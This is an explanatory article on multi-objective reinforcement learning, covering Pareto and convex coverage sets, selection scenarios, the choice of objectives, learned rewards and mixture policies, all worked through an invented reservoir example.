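# Pareto coverage sets in multi-objective reinforcement learning as a way to postpone value trade-offs

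## Vector rewards and the idea of leaving the trade-off for later

Multi-objective reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning for tasks with several conflicting goals. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the one way of behaving that does best on a single score. Multi-objective methods can instead return a set of options, each with a different balance between the goals, and let people pick one. A Pareto coverage set is guaranteed to include a best option for whoever picks, whatever their priorities, provided that doing better on a goal never counts against an option. Engineers can therefore compute the set before anyone has decided how much each goal matters.

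### One reward and several

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a number, the reward. Over many attempts it learns to act so that the rewards add up to as much as possible. The standard mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward function, a probability distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends on the present state and action alone. A policy is a rule that tells the agent what to do in each situation. Its value is the total it earns on average,

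V = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …],

where r₁ is the reward after the first step and E stands for the average over chance events. Since V is one number, any two policies either tie or have a clear winner, and "the best policy" has a plain meaning.

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Water Management* (Osika, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2025) models the Nile basin as a task in which a policy decides, every month for 20 years, what share of the water to release from each of four dams. The state is the storage in the four reservoirs plus the month. The four objectives concern the irrigation shortfalls of Egypt and of Sudan, the water level at Egypt's High Aswan Dam, and the hydropower from the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam. Negotiations between the three countries have stalled, and combining the objectives into one reward means taking a position in their dispute. A multi-objective Markov decision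 process (MOMDP) keeps the objectives separate. It differs from an MDP only in that the reward is a vector, with one number for each objective. Rewards add up over time separately for each objective, so each policy has a value vector, the list of expected totals it earns.

*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Pareto Frontier Approximation Supplementary Material* (2014) describes a smaller reservoir model with two objectives. The flood reward is minus the height by which the lake rises above a threshold, and the irrigation reward is minus the amount by which the release falls short of demand. The worked example below is a simplified variant of that model with invented numbers. Each of five policies for one reservoir gets two scores per season, one for water supply and one for flood safety, and higher is better on both.

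| Policy | Water supply | Flood safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 |
| B | 8 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 6 |
| D | 3 | 9 |
| E | 4 | 5 |

B supplies more water than E and is equally safe, and C is better than E on both counts. One policy Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one, so B and C both dominate E. Someone who cares a great deal about floods might still prefer E to A, but they would prefer either B or C to E, so we can discard E.

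Dominance does not rank A, B, C and D against one another, because each step down the table from A to D gives up water and gains safety. These four make up the Pareto front, the set of all policies that no available policy dominates. Dominance ranks only two of the ten possible pairs of policies. More computing cannot rank the other eight, because that requires a judgement about how much flood safety a unit of water is worth.

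A utility function supplies that judgement. It turns a value vector into one number, so that all policies can take a place in one ranking; older papers call it a scalarization function. The commonest form is a weighted sum, here

u = w × (water supply) + (1 − w) × (flood safety),

with w between 0 and 1. At w = 0.6 the order is B (6.8), A (6.4), C (6.0), D (5.4), E (4.4). At w = 0.3 it is D (7.2), C (6.0), B (5.9), E (4.7), A (3.7). Every pair now has an order, even A and E, which change places between the two weightings. Extending a partial ranking in this way, until it covers every pair, is a completion. A theorem of 1930 guarantees that every partial ranking has at least one. This one has 40, if ties do not count: any order will do that keeps E below both B and C. Weighted sums generate nine of the 40. An engineer who writes w into the reward function before training has picked one of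 those nine without having seen a single policy.

### Three scenarios and three phases

Fixing w at the start and training once takes little compute, and Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis supports it in principle. Sutton, a founder of the field, proposed that everything people mean by goals comes down to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. In *Multi-Objective Planning under Uncertainty*, Whiteson and Roijers (2016) concede that pointing to the many objectives of real problems does not answer this hypothesis, since one can always ask why not combine them. They call this the weak argument, and their strong argument is that combining objectives in advance is sometimes impossible, infeasible or undesirable.

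The three adjectives correspond to three scenarios that Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues had set out in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2013). The scenarios divide the work into phases. In the planning phase (or learning phase, if the agent must discover how its environment works), an algorithm computes one or more policies. In the selection phase, one is chosen, either by a person or by a formula. In the execution phase, the agent follows it.

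In the unknown weights scenario, w is a number that becomes known only after planning. For example, a public transport system may try to cut both travel times and pollution. Economists can express both in money, but the price of pollution credits changes from day to day, and computing a new plan for every price may take too long. The operator instead computes, once, a set that contains a best policy for any price. Once the price is known, choosing a policy from the set takes only arithmetic. In the reservoir example, if the operator learns on the first day of the season that w is 0.6, the best choice is policy B.

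In the decision support scenario, nobody states w. For example, a new train line might spoil a fine view whose worth the designer cannot state, or the designer might be a committee whose members want different things. The users instead look through the set and choose from it. Roijers and colleagues make the substantial assumption that even here, an implicit utility function guides the users' choice.

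In the known weights scenario, w is available from the start, so the algorithm returns one policy and there is no selection phase. If the utility function is a weighted sum, ordinary methods suffice, as Whiteson and Roijers note. With other functions, the utility of the summed rewards may not equal the sum of their utilities, and standard algorithms rely on the two being equal. Suppose the town judges the reservoir by the lower of its two totals. One season under A and one under D add up to (13, 10), so the utility is 10. Taking the lower score within each season and then adding gives 1 + 3 = 4. Someone could still write the objectives as one number, but the resulting problem might be very hard to solve.

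| Scenario | When w is available | What planning returns | How selection works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown weights | After planning, before execution | A set of policies | A formula finds the highest score for the given w |
| Decision support | Never stated | A set of policies | People inspect the set and choose |
| Known weights | Before planning | One policy | No selection phase |

Leaving the trade-off for later postpones only the completion of the ranking. With a single tuned reward, or in the known weights scenario, the ranking is completed before planning. In the unknown weights and decision support scenarios, it is completed in the selection phase, after planning and before execution. The rest of the MOMDP, namely which objectives to include, how to measure them, and how the environment behaves, is still specified before planning. Planning also still requires an assumption about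 what kinds of utility function the chooser might have, because that determines which set to compute.

Data can also be collected before anyone chooses a trade-off. *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models* (2026) starts from the observation that users often state their preferences only after the data are in. Its procedures sample every state-action pair the same number of times in a single round, then produce policies for different weightings of the objectives without returning to the simulator.

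*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) adds three scenarios in which the phases are less clearly separated. The agent may question the user while it is still learning, the user's preferences may change over time, or the user may pick a policy, review it and change their mind.

### Why choosing late might be easier

Roijers and colleagues admit that in all these cases one could in principle put a number on everything beforehand. For example, one could price the lost view by measuring the fall in nearby house prices. But they object that this forces people to state their preferences in an unnatural form. Setting w means weighing hypothetical trade-offs, which they say can be much harder than choosing from actual alternatives. They take this point from decision analysis, where analysts usually show people the alternatives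 before asking what they prefer.

In the reservoir case, deciding the trade-off early means settling how many points of flood safety one point of water is worth in general. If the town waits, it can instead choose between B, which offers five more points of water, and D, which offers four more points of safety. A council can debate that choice, and it can skip questions that turn out not to matter, such as whether w should be 0.5 or 0.6, since B is best either way.

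A small experiment bears on half of this claim. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners, all with advanced degrees, to set the eight weights in the reward for a simulated moon lander. The participants watched 15 pairs of clips, with an expert's preferred clip marked in each, and had to find weights that agreed with the expert, so they did not have to decide what they wanted themselves. Five of them saw the total reward their weights gave to each clip. They made about 50 adjustments on average, and agents trained on their final rewards landed on the pad in 20% of trials. The other six also saw a score for how well their weights matched the expert's choices. They averaged 44 adjustments, and their agents landed on the pad in 63% of trials. The groups are tiny and the standard errors are around 20 points, so the gap should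 be treated with caution. Still, these specialists knew which behaviour to aim for and found it laborious to express it as weights. The study did not test whether they would have done better picking from a finished set of policies.

### The case against tuning one reward by hand

In practice, most engineers revise the weights after seeing how the agent behaves. Hayes and colleagues describe the usual routine for a reservoir. The designer sets a large penalty for floods, a reward for power output and a penalty for unmet irrigation demand, trains the agent and looks at what it does, then adjusts the numbers and retrains until they find its behaviour acceptable. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. Mone, Osika and colleagues (2026),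 in *Objective-Behavior Alignment*, still describe the practice as nearly universal.

This routine lets people choose after seeing real behaviour, but only one policy at a time, and only among the policies somebody happened to try. This is the first complaint of Hayes and colleagues, who call the process semi-blind. If an engineer tries w = 0.7, she gets policy A and may find its flood risk alarming. She might then try 0.3, get D, and stop there because D is acceptable. She would never learn about B, which has eight points of water and five of safety and would have come up for any w between 4/9 and 2/3.

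Weights also give poor control over outcomes, because doubling the weight on an objective does not double the outcome. In the reservoir example, raising w from 0.45 to 0.66 changes nothing because B still scores highest, but at 0.67 A scores highest and flood safety drops from 5 to 1. Mone and colleagues warn that a small change in weights can also produce drastically different behaviour in trained agents.

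With exact optimisation, putting more weight on water never yields less water, but real training doesn't guarantee this. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports on two language models trained to write process models (formal descriptions of workflows), using rewards that put extra weight on different aspects of quality. For Llama 3.1, the smaller model, every weighted reward gave worse results on every aspect than the reward without extra weight, including the aspect it was meant to improve. For the larger Qwen 2.5, every weighted reward raised pragmatic quality and lowered syntactic quality, whichever aspect had the extra weight.

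Politically, the most serious complaint is that guessing at weights means, in the words of Hayes and colleagues, "putting decision power where it does not belong: with the engineers". An engineer who writes the reservoir's reward has to guess both what the government wants and how the agent will respond, and if the result is wrong, it is hard to tell which guess was at fault. Driving involves even more parties. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) count passengers, pedestrians, cyclists, residents, manufacturers and regulators among those with a stake in the reward, and expect the right balance to differ between regions.

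*TherapyGym* (2026), a project on therapy chatbots, shows how routine such a decision can seem to the people making it. The developers trained a chatbot on a reward that combined nine equally weighted ratings of therapeutic skill with a penalty for safety violations. They tried penalties of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1.0. With no penalty, the rate of violations rose from 0.13 to 0.43, and the two largest penalties often destabilised training, so they chose 0.1. That value may well be sensible, but how much therapeutic skill is worth how many violations is a question for clinicians and patients, and the developers answered it while getting the training to run. If they had given clinicians the results of the stable runs and let them choose, this would have been the decision support scenario, with only a few options.

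Hayes and colleagues raise three further objections to a single reward. First, a single score explains little. At w = 0.6, policy B beats C by 0.8, but the value vectors show that B gives two more points of water and one less of safety, so a critic can say whether the flood estimate or the priorities look wrong. Second, some preferences fit no weighted sum. The town that judges each policy by the lower of its two totals would choose C, which no value of w ranks first. Third, people change their minds, and an agent trained on a single reward then needs retraining.

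Language models have begun to take over the tuning. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes a reward, trains a policy on it, and revises the reward based on the results. Most of the rewards are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the weights. This saves the engineer work, but it gives the people affected by the weights no more say in choosing them.

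Finding a set of policies takes more computing than finding one, which is why designers usually fall back on a weighted sum, as Mone and colleagues acknowledge. A set also solves only some of the problems in reward design. Booth and colleagues had 30 experts write rewards for a simple grid world in which an agent must drink before it can eat, and 53% wrote a reward whose optimal policy departed significantly from what they intended. In the comparison of automated systems, a robot trained to scratch a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark's own reward, but at one point it pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. If none of the objectives measures the force on the arm, a set of policies gives the chooser no way to ask for less of it.

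## Choosing the objectives, the part that cannot be postponed

Suppose the town already has its set of five reservoir policies when a group of anglers asks how each one affects fish. An engineer then scores them all on a third objective, fish habitat.

| Policy | Water supply | Flood safety | Fish habitat |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| D | 3 | 9 | 3 |
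| E | 4 | 5 | 9 |

B and C both dominated E when the only objectives were water and flood safety. With fish habitat as a third objective, no policy dominates E, because none comes close to its habitat score of 9. E can also be the best choice for people who don't care mainly about fish. If fish habitat has weight f and the remaining 1 − f is split between water and flood safety in the ratio w to 1 − w, then at w = 0.6, E has the highest score once f exceeds about 0.26. It also scores highest when all three objectives have equal weight.

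In practice, the engineer could not have recovered E with any value of w, because the two-objective run discarded it before anyone saw it, and a learning algorithm might never have found it. The town could still measure fish habitat under A, B, C and D, see that none scores above 3, and conclude that reservoirs are simply bad for fish.

Adding an objective never removes a policy from the Pareto front, except when policies tie on all the original objectives, because an undominated policy stays ahead of each rival on at least one of them. Including an unnecessary objective is therefore a much less serious mistake than omitting one that matters. The chooser can give the unnecessary objective no weight, so the town has only wasted some computing, but the chooser cannot make up for a missing objective in the selection phase.

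The reward function for each objective matters in the same way. A flood reward based on lake height gives the same penalty whether the water floods a meadow or a street. An engineer who counted flooded homes instead would get different scores for the same five policies, and perhaps a different front.

Lists of objectives also go out of date. In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning*, a review of the field's ethics, Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon give the example of a self-driving car with objectives for speed, cost and comfort, a list that could miss newer concerns such as environmental impact. Ideally the car would add the new objective and keep what it had already learned, but they knew of no study of reward vectors that change in size.

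### Could one reward be enough?

Nobody would need a list of objectives if a single reward could cover everything. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that intelligence and all its abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. Their reward is a single number, which they say can represent weighted combinations of objectives as well as attitudes to risk. Sutton is a co-author, but unlike his reward hypothesis, this proposal is about the abilities an agent picks up in pursuing whatever goal the reward expresses.

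Their best evidence is AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which learned Go from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Earlier researchers had treated openings, shape and endgames as separate problems. AlphaZero learned to balance influence against territory and attack against defence without a separate objective for any of them. A single reward can clearly produce well-judged trade-offs. But in Go only the win counts, so the right balance between territory and influence is whichever one wins more games. Water supply and flood safety have no agreed final score that would determine how much of one to give up for the other.

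Silver and colleagues also suggest that the choice of reward may hardly matter for intelligence. An agent rewarded for collecting round pebbles might learn to use tools, persuade people and run a company. If so, almost any reward would be enough to build a capable agent, but a town would still have to decide what the agent should use its abilities for.

*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is the main reply from the multi-objective side. Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues had made a related case in *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem* (2018). They observed that the ethical, legal and safety frameworks proposed for constraining AI all require decisions to account for several factors that may conflict.

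The mathematical part of the reply is that weighted sums miss some policies on the front, such as C, and that some preferences cannot be represented by a single number of any kind. Vamplew and colleagues give the example of a lexicographic order, which ranks options on one objective and uses the next only to break ties. No single number can represent such an order when objectives can take any value on a continuous scale, but this matters little for a short list of policies. Ranking the reservoir policies on flood safety first and water second gives D, C, B, E, A, and the weighted sum at w = 0.3 gives the same order.

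Vamplew and colleagues' better argument is that nobody should expect the people who write rewards to get them right, "especially not in one go". Priorities also change, which is easier to handle if the agent has learned about each component separately. They concede that an agent with a single reward might develop multi-objective abilities on its own. Evolution selected only for reproduction, yet it produced animals with separate drives for hunger, thirst and avoiding pain. But they think it more practical to design the objectives in. The concession does little to weaken their argument, because objectives that an agent developed internally would not come with labels a council could read.

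People who cannot specify one reward correctly on the first attempt will probably not get a list of three right either. Vamplew and colleagues argue that several rewards are typically easier to specify than one that captures everything. This is plausible, but they do not test it. To allow for mistakes, they propose a cycle in which overseers review the agent's actions and adjust the agent. If the overseers dislike a trade-off, they can select another policy without retraining. If the value estimates are wrong, the agent needs more training. If the overseers identify a new objective, they may have to change the system.

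They illustrate the benefits with a parrot that gets loose in an automated factory. The system recognises an animal, detects that it has never had to trade animal safety against production, and tries to contact a responsible human or shut down. This works only because animal safety was already one of its objectives; otherwise the system would have no trade-off to be uncertain about.

### One objective per value or one per stakeholder

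In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) describe two ways to define objectives. They draw on *Position*, by Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), a roadmap for AI systems that serve people with different values. In the first design, each objective is a value, such as personal freedom or environmental impact. In the second, each objective is a stakeholder instead, and its reward is a single number for how well the agent serves that person or group.

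In the stakeholder design, a welfare function then combines the stakeholders' scores. One candidate, the generalised Gini function, sorts the scores from lowest to highest and gives the lowest the most weight. Another is Nash social welfare, the geometric mean of the scores. Its advantage is that rescaling one stakeholder's scores does not change the ranking.

The reservoir tables so far use the value design. To convert the original two objectives, suppose the farmers weight them at w = 0.8 and the riverside residents at w = 0.4.

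| Policy | Farmers | Residents |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8.2 | 4.6 |
| B | 7.4 | 6.2 |
| C | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| D | 4.2 | 6.6 |
| E | 4.2 | 4.6 |

B now dominates C, so the front shrinks to A, B and D. If a wet winter then frightens the residents and their w falls to 0.2, they prefer C (6.0) to B (5.6), but C is no longer in the set. The stakeholder design postpones the trade-off between farmers and residents but fixes in advance how each group trades off water against flood safety.

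Having one objective per stakeholder does make it easier to include a minority concern. If the objectives are values, the anglers must persuade whoever draws up the list to include fish habitat. If they are stakeholders, the anglers only need to be recognized as a group, and their score can then include fish habitat even if no one else cares about it. But leaving out the anglers is as final as leaving out fish habitat, and anything that matters to no listed group is also left out.

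Vamplew and colleagues also sketch a combination of the two. The objectives are values, each stakeholder has a personal utility function over them, and a welfare function combines the resulting utilities when a policy is selected. This would postpone both kinds of trade-off, but in 2024 they knew of no agent that worked this way. They saw a step toward one in PRISM, a dataset in which people rate language models' answers on attributes such as factuality, safety and creativity, and state how much each attribute matters to them. PRISM is entirely in English and its raters are online workers. Somebody also had to choose its attributes, and Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the attributes by which users may steer a model can be subjective or arbitrary.

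### How long the list can be

A long list of objectives would be safer than a short one, because a missing objective does more harm than a superfluous one. But Vamplew and colleagues warn that most algorithms are efficient only for a small number of objectives, and that most research considers two to four. Psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, a natural starting point for the value design, would require ten objectives. Using one per stakeholder could require many more, and the space an algorithm has to search grows exponentially with the number of objectives.

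Designers can shorten the list of objectives by merging some of them, but merging also settles a trade-off. Suppose the town averages flood safety and fish habitat into one score for "river health". Policy D then scores 3 for water and 6 for the river, while E scores 4 and 7. E dominates D, so D drops out of the coverage set even though it protects best against floods.

Park and Sung (2025), in *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, automate the merging by compressing the reward vector into fewer dimensions while the agent learns. Their method clearly outperformed earlier methods in tests that included an environment with sixteen objectives. It also preserves Pareto optimality, but that alone does not guarantee that every option survives. The farmers' and residents' scores preserve it too, because A, B and D were all undominated before the merging,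 yet C was still lost.

One language-model project handled nineteen objectives, including honesty, verbosity and safety, but it adjusts the trade-off to the context rather than giving people a set to choose from. In robotics, *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) still describes exact Pareto methods as intractable in high-dimensional problems, and approximations as computationally demanding when there are many objectives. None of these results is a full coverage set for ten values, so a town that wanted one would have to accept an approximation or merge some of the values first.

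### Objectives learned from people

Few people could write a reward function for "security" by hand. An alternative is to learn it. Researchers show people pairs of trajectories, which are records of what an agent did step by step, and ask which of the two serves a given value better. They then fit a reward function that predicts the answers, usually through the Bradley–Terry model:

P(people prefer τ to τ′) = exp R(τ) / (exp R(τ) + exp R(τ′)),

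where R(τ) is the total learned reward along trajectory τ. Doing this once for each value produces a learned reward vector. The names of the values come first, so the data determine what "security" means in the task but not whether it is on the list.

Every policy in the set depends on this one vector. If a policy's score on objective i is wrong by εᵢ, its weighted score is wrong by the sum of all the wᵢεᵢ, so an error in one objective affects every weighting that gives that objective any weight. Suppose the learned flood reward scores policy A 6 instead of 1. A then appears as (10, 6) and dominates B, C and E. Only A and D remain, and anyone with w above 0.3 gets A, believing it is reasonably safe. Training tends to favor policies with such overestimates because it selects for high scores. Comparing the policies does not expose the error, since the same faulty measure was used to score them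 all.

How much damage this does seems to depend on the data. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested it on simulated firefighters with two values, professionalism (best practice) and proximity (saving lives at all costs). They used 10,000 pairs of trajectories, labelled with which one was better and by how much. The learned rewards agreed with the true ones on over 98% of new pairs, whatever the weights. A second algorithm then inferred each firefighter's weights from its behaviour, and even using the learned rewards instead of the true ones, its estimates were within about 0.002 of the true weights.

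The same kind of task failed when the data were scarcer and coarser. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) simulated fifteen firefighters with five different weightings. Each firefighter supplied 100 comparisons per value, which recorded only the preferred trajectory or a tie. Rewards learned from this fixed batch ranked about 86% of unseen pairs correctly on each value, but the policies trained on these rewards were incompetent. Their hypervolume, a measure of how much a set of policies improves on a baseline, was zero in all ten runs, compared with 40.5 with the true rewards. The researchers attribute this to the learned rewards failing to generalise to situations that arose once an agent began to act on them.

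The remedy was to have the algorithm also collect comparisons of trajectories from its own ongoing training, which raised accuracy to between 95% and 97% and hypervolume to about 39. Even then, only 47.1% of the policies it chose for groups of firefighters lay exactly on the true front, though the rest were close. In a driving task with three values, accuracy on comfort reached only 75%. High test accuracy on a fixed dataset of human judgements is therefore weak evidence that the resulting set contains the policies it should.

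People's weights are hard to learn when two objectives move together. In a simulation based on Shanghai's road network, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues modelled a driver who gave no weight to sustainability, 0.33 to comfort and 0.67 to efficiency. The algorithm inferred weights of 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45, yet still predicted the driver's routes perfectly, because roads that save time there also tend to save fuel. If a new road saved time but burned more fuel, the inferred weights could predict the wrong route. An analyst who had only the routes might even treat sustainability and efficiency as one objective and drop one of them.

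Both studies simulate people whose preferences are weighted sums. The work on societies also assumes that people nearly agree on what each value means, so that groups differ only in how much weight they give it. That might not be true in the reservoir town, where residents might take flood safety to mean dry cellars and farmers might take it to mean dry fields. The algorithm would then fit one flood reward to both groups, and no choice of w could separate the two meanings afterwards.

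## Which set of policies to ask for

Once the town has settled its objectives, the engineer has to decide which policies to compute and hand over. In the original two-objective example, four policies are on the Pareto front: A (10,1), B (8,5), C (6,6) and D (3,9). The engineer could hand over all four, but some towns would do just as well with three, and for others the averages in the table are not enough to tell which policies belong in the set.

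Many papers take the Pareto front as the set to find. Roijers and colleagues call this the axiomatic approach and argue for starting from the chooser's utility function instead. They assume that such a function, stated or not, guides the final choice, so they count a set as complete if it contains a best policy for every utility function the chooser might have. This utility-based approach is now the more common one, according to *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

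### The definitions

Let Π be all the policies the agent may follow, V(π) the value vector of policy π, and Φ the class of utility functions the chooser might have. The undominated set contains every policy that is best for at least one function in Φ:

U(Π) = {π ∈ Π : for some u ∈ Φ, u(V(π)) ≥ u(V(π′)) for all π′ ∈ Π}.

This can be more than anybody needs, because policies may tie for best. A coverage set is any subset of U(Π) that still serves every chooser:

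CS(Π) ⊆ U(Π), and for every u ∈ Φ there is a π ∈ CS(Π) with u(V(π)) ≥ u(V(π′)) for all π′ ∈ Π.

A task has only one undominated set but may have many coverage sets, and ideally an algorithm finds the smallest.

If Φ contains only weighted sums, the undominated set is called the convex hull, and a coverage set is called a convex coverage set. In the reservoir example, the weighted scores are 1 + 9w for A, 5 + 3w for B, 6 for C, 9 − 6w for D and 5 − w for E. A scores highest when w is above 2/3, B when it is between 4/9 and 2/3, and D when it is below 4/9. C never scores highest. It comes closest at w = 4/9, where B and D both score 6.33. So {A, B, D} is a convex coverage set. If the engineer found another policy that scored (5.5, 7), it would tie with B and D only at w = 4/9, so it would belong to the convex hull, but a convex coverage set could leave it out.

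C is still a reasonable choice. Roijers and colleagues imagine a mining company with three possible sites. Two sites have one mineral each, and the third has both minerals but less of each. The owner may prefer the mixed site because it partly satisfies clients with different interests, even if no pair of prices makes it the most profitable. Similarly, the town picks C because it judges a policy by the lower of its two scores.

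To serve choosers like these, Φ has to include every function that never falls when an objective improves. The relevant sets are then the Pareto front and the Pareto coverage set:

PF(Π) = {π ∈ Π : no π′ ∈ Π Pareto-dominates π};

PCS(Π) ⊆ PF(Π), and for every π′ ∈ Π there is a π ∈ PCS(Π) that dominates π′ or has the same value vector.

The Pareto front and a Pareto coverage set of minimal size differ only when several policies share a value vector. The front then includes all of those policies, while the minimal set keeps one. A Pareto coverage set is required to lie within the front because a utility function that gives every policy the same number also never falls, and under that function even E counts as a best policy.

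Without knowing more about the chooser, nobody can safely remove any more policies from the front. Roijers and colleagues show this with the Tchebycheff function, which measures how far a policy falls short of an ideal point on each objective and weights the shortfalls. The best policy is the one whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest, with a tiny extra term to break ties. Every policy on the front is best under this function for some weights. For example, C is best if the ideal point is (10, 9) and w = 0.45. Its weighted shortfalls are 0.45 × 4 = 1.8 and 0.55 × 3 = 1.65, so its largest is 1.8, compared with 2.2 for B, 3.15 for D and 4.4 for A.

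All these sets also depend on the distribution of starting states. A policy may belong to a coverage set for one distribution but not for another, so a set computed for a full reservoir could be wrong after a dry winter.

### The six cases of the taxonomy

Roijers and colleagues sort tasks by the class of utility functions, whether the chooser accepts policies that involve chance, and whether the algorithm must return one policy or several. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same situation, and a stationary policy depends only on the current state, not on how much time has passed.

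| Utility function | One policy (known weights) | Several policies (unknown weights, decision support) |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | One deterministic stationary policy | Convex coverage set of deterministic stationary policies |
| Any increasing function, no chance | One deterministic policy, possibly non-stationary | Pareto coverage set of deterministic policies, possibly non-stationary |
| Any increasing function, chance allowed | One mixture of deterministic stationary policies | Convex coverage set of deterministic stationary policies, to be mixed as needed |

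With a weighted sum and a known w, the task reduces to an ordinary MDP. A classical theorem guarantees that an ordinary MDP has an optimal policy that is deterministic and stationary, so randomizing cannot improve on it. If w is unknown, the same reasoning applies to each value of w, so a convex coverage set of deterministic stationary policies is enough. Hayes and colleagues note that a finite set of this kind always exists when there are finitely many states and actions.

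The theorem fails for other utility functions. Roijers and colleagues adapt an example that White published in 1982, in which there is one state and three actions, with rewards (3,0), (0,3) and (1,1). If the agent must always repeat the same action, all three resulting policies are on the Pareto front. Always taking (1,1) has the value vector (1/(1−γ), 1/(1−γ)). But an agent that alternates between the first two actions, starting with (3,0), earns

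(3/(1−γ²), 3γ/(1−γ²)).

Since 1−γ² = (1−γ)(1+γ), alternating is better than always taking (1,1) on the first objective when 3/(1+γ) exceeds 1, which is always true, and on the second when 3γ/(1+γ) exceeds 1, which is true when γ is above 0.5. At γ = 0.9, always taking (1,1) is worth (10, 10), while alternating is worth about (15.8, 14.2). An algorithm that considers only stationary policies would offer the chooser (10, 10) as a balanced option and miss one that is over 40% better on both objectives.

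This is why the middle row of the table includes non-stationary policies, both when the chooser's utility function is known and one policy is enough, and when it is unknown and the algorithm must return a Pareto coverage set. It also makes these cases the hardest to compute. With a single reward, an agent can find the best policy by choosing the action with the highest value in each state. In a task without a fixed end, that procedure cannot produce a policy that alternates, because the values depend on the state and the state never changes.

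### Mixing policies

If the chooser accepts chance, the engineer can combine deterministic policies into a mixture policy, which picks one of them at random at the start of a run and then follows it. Its value vector is the average of their value vectors, weighted by the probabilities. Suppose the town draws lots every season and follows B with probability 0.7 and D with probability 0.3. On average it gets

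0.7 × (8,5) + 0.3 × (3,9) = (6.5, 6.2),

which dominates C. Any probability of B between 0.6 and 0.75 would also do. The town that looks at the lower of its two averages does best by following B two-thirds of the time, which gives 6.33 on both.

The policies in a mixture have to be neighbours on the convex hull. For example, an even mixture of A and D gives (6.5, 5), but B lies between them and dominates that mixture.

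The same trick works in general. If some policy were better than every mixture of neighbours, it would score highest for some w, and then a deterministic stationary policy would score at least as high for that w and would already be in the convex coverage set. So A, B and D are enough to construct a best policy for anyone who judges by averages, whatever the shape of their utility function. Roijers and colleagues conclude that only one of the six cases requires a Pareto coverage set, a point they had not seen stated before, although Pareto optimality is the standard notion in the field. That case asks for several policies, allows any increasing utility function and permits only deterministic policies.

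The term is now used more broadly. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) allows policies that randomise in every state. It defines a Pareto coverage set as any set of policies whose value vectors make up the whole front. With randomisation, the front is usually a continuous curve or surface, so the set is infinite, but A, B and D still describe it completely.

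Instead of drawing lots at the start, an agent can also randomise its actions during the task. For tasks that minimise long-run average costs, *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that a policy can reach any point between two neighbouring deterministic policies by randomising in at most one state. But with a nonlinear utility function, the best point may lie inside a face of the front, between more than two policies, and the agent may then have to randomise in several states.

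Stochastic policies are particularly useful to anyone who wants balance between objectives. In *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and Cao (2025) prove that for concave welfare functions, such as the generalised Gini function, some stochastic policy does at least as well as the best deterministic one. This doesn't guarantee an improvement, since deterministic policies are a special case of stochastic ones, but an improvement is possible. If the Gini weights are 0.7 on the lower score and 0.3 on the higher, C is the best of the five policies at 6.0, while the mixture that uses B two-thirds of the time reaches 6.33.

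### Averages or single outcomes

The mixture beats C only if the town cares about averages. Suppose each policy delivers exactly its listed scores every season. The 0.7 mixture then gives the town (8,5) in seven seasons out of ten and (3,9) in the other three, but never the average, (6.5, 6.2). The lower of the two scores is 5 in the first case and 3 in the second, so it averages 4.4, while C's lower score is 6 every season.

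These are two different ways of applying the same utility function. Let R be the vector of total rewards from one run. Then

SER: u(E[R]);  ESR: E[u(R)].

Scalarized expected returns (SER) apply the utility function to the average outcome, while expected scalarized returns (ESR) apply it to each outcome and then average the results. In the example, the mixture scores 6.2 under SER and 4.4 under ESR. The two criteria agree when the utility function is a weighted sum, because the weighted sum of the averages equals the average of the weighted sums. A convex coverage set therefore contains an optimal policy for every weighted-sum utility function under either criterion. For other utility functions, the criteria can favour different policies. The table of six cases assumes SER.

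The choice between scalarised expected returns (SER) and expected scalarised returns (ESR) depends on who experiences the outcomes and how often. Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*, give the example of commuters choosing between a fast taxi and a cheap train. A commuter with a monthly travel budget who needs to be on time on 75% of days can let good days make up for bad ones, so SER applies. ESR applies to a commuter who cannot be late on any day. Roijers and colleagues recommend SER when the same user runs the policy many times and the returns accumulate, and ESR when the policy runs only a few times or each run affects a different person.

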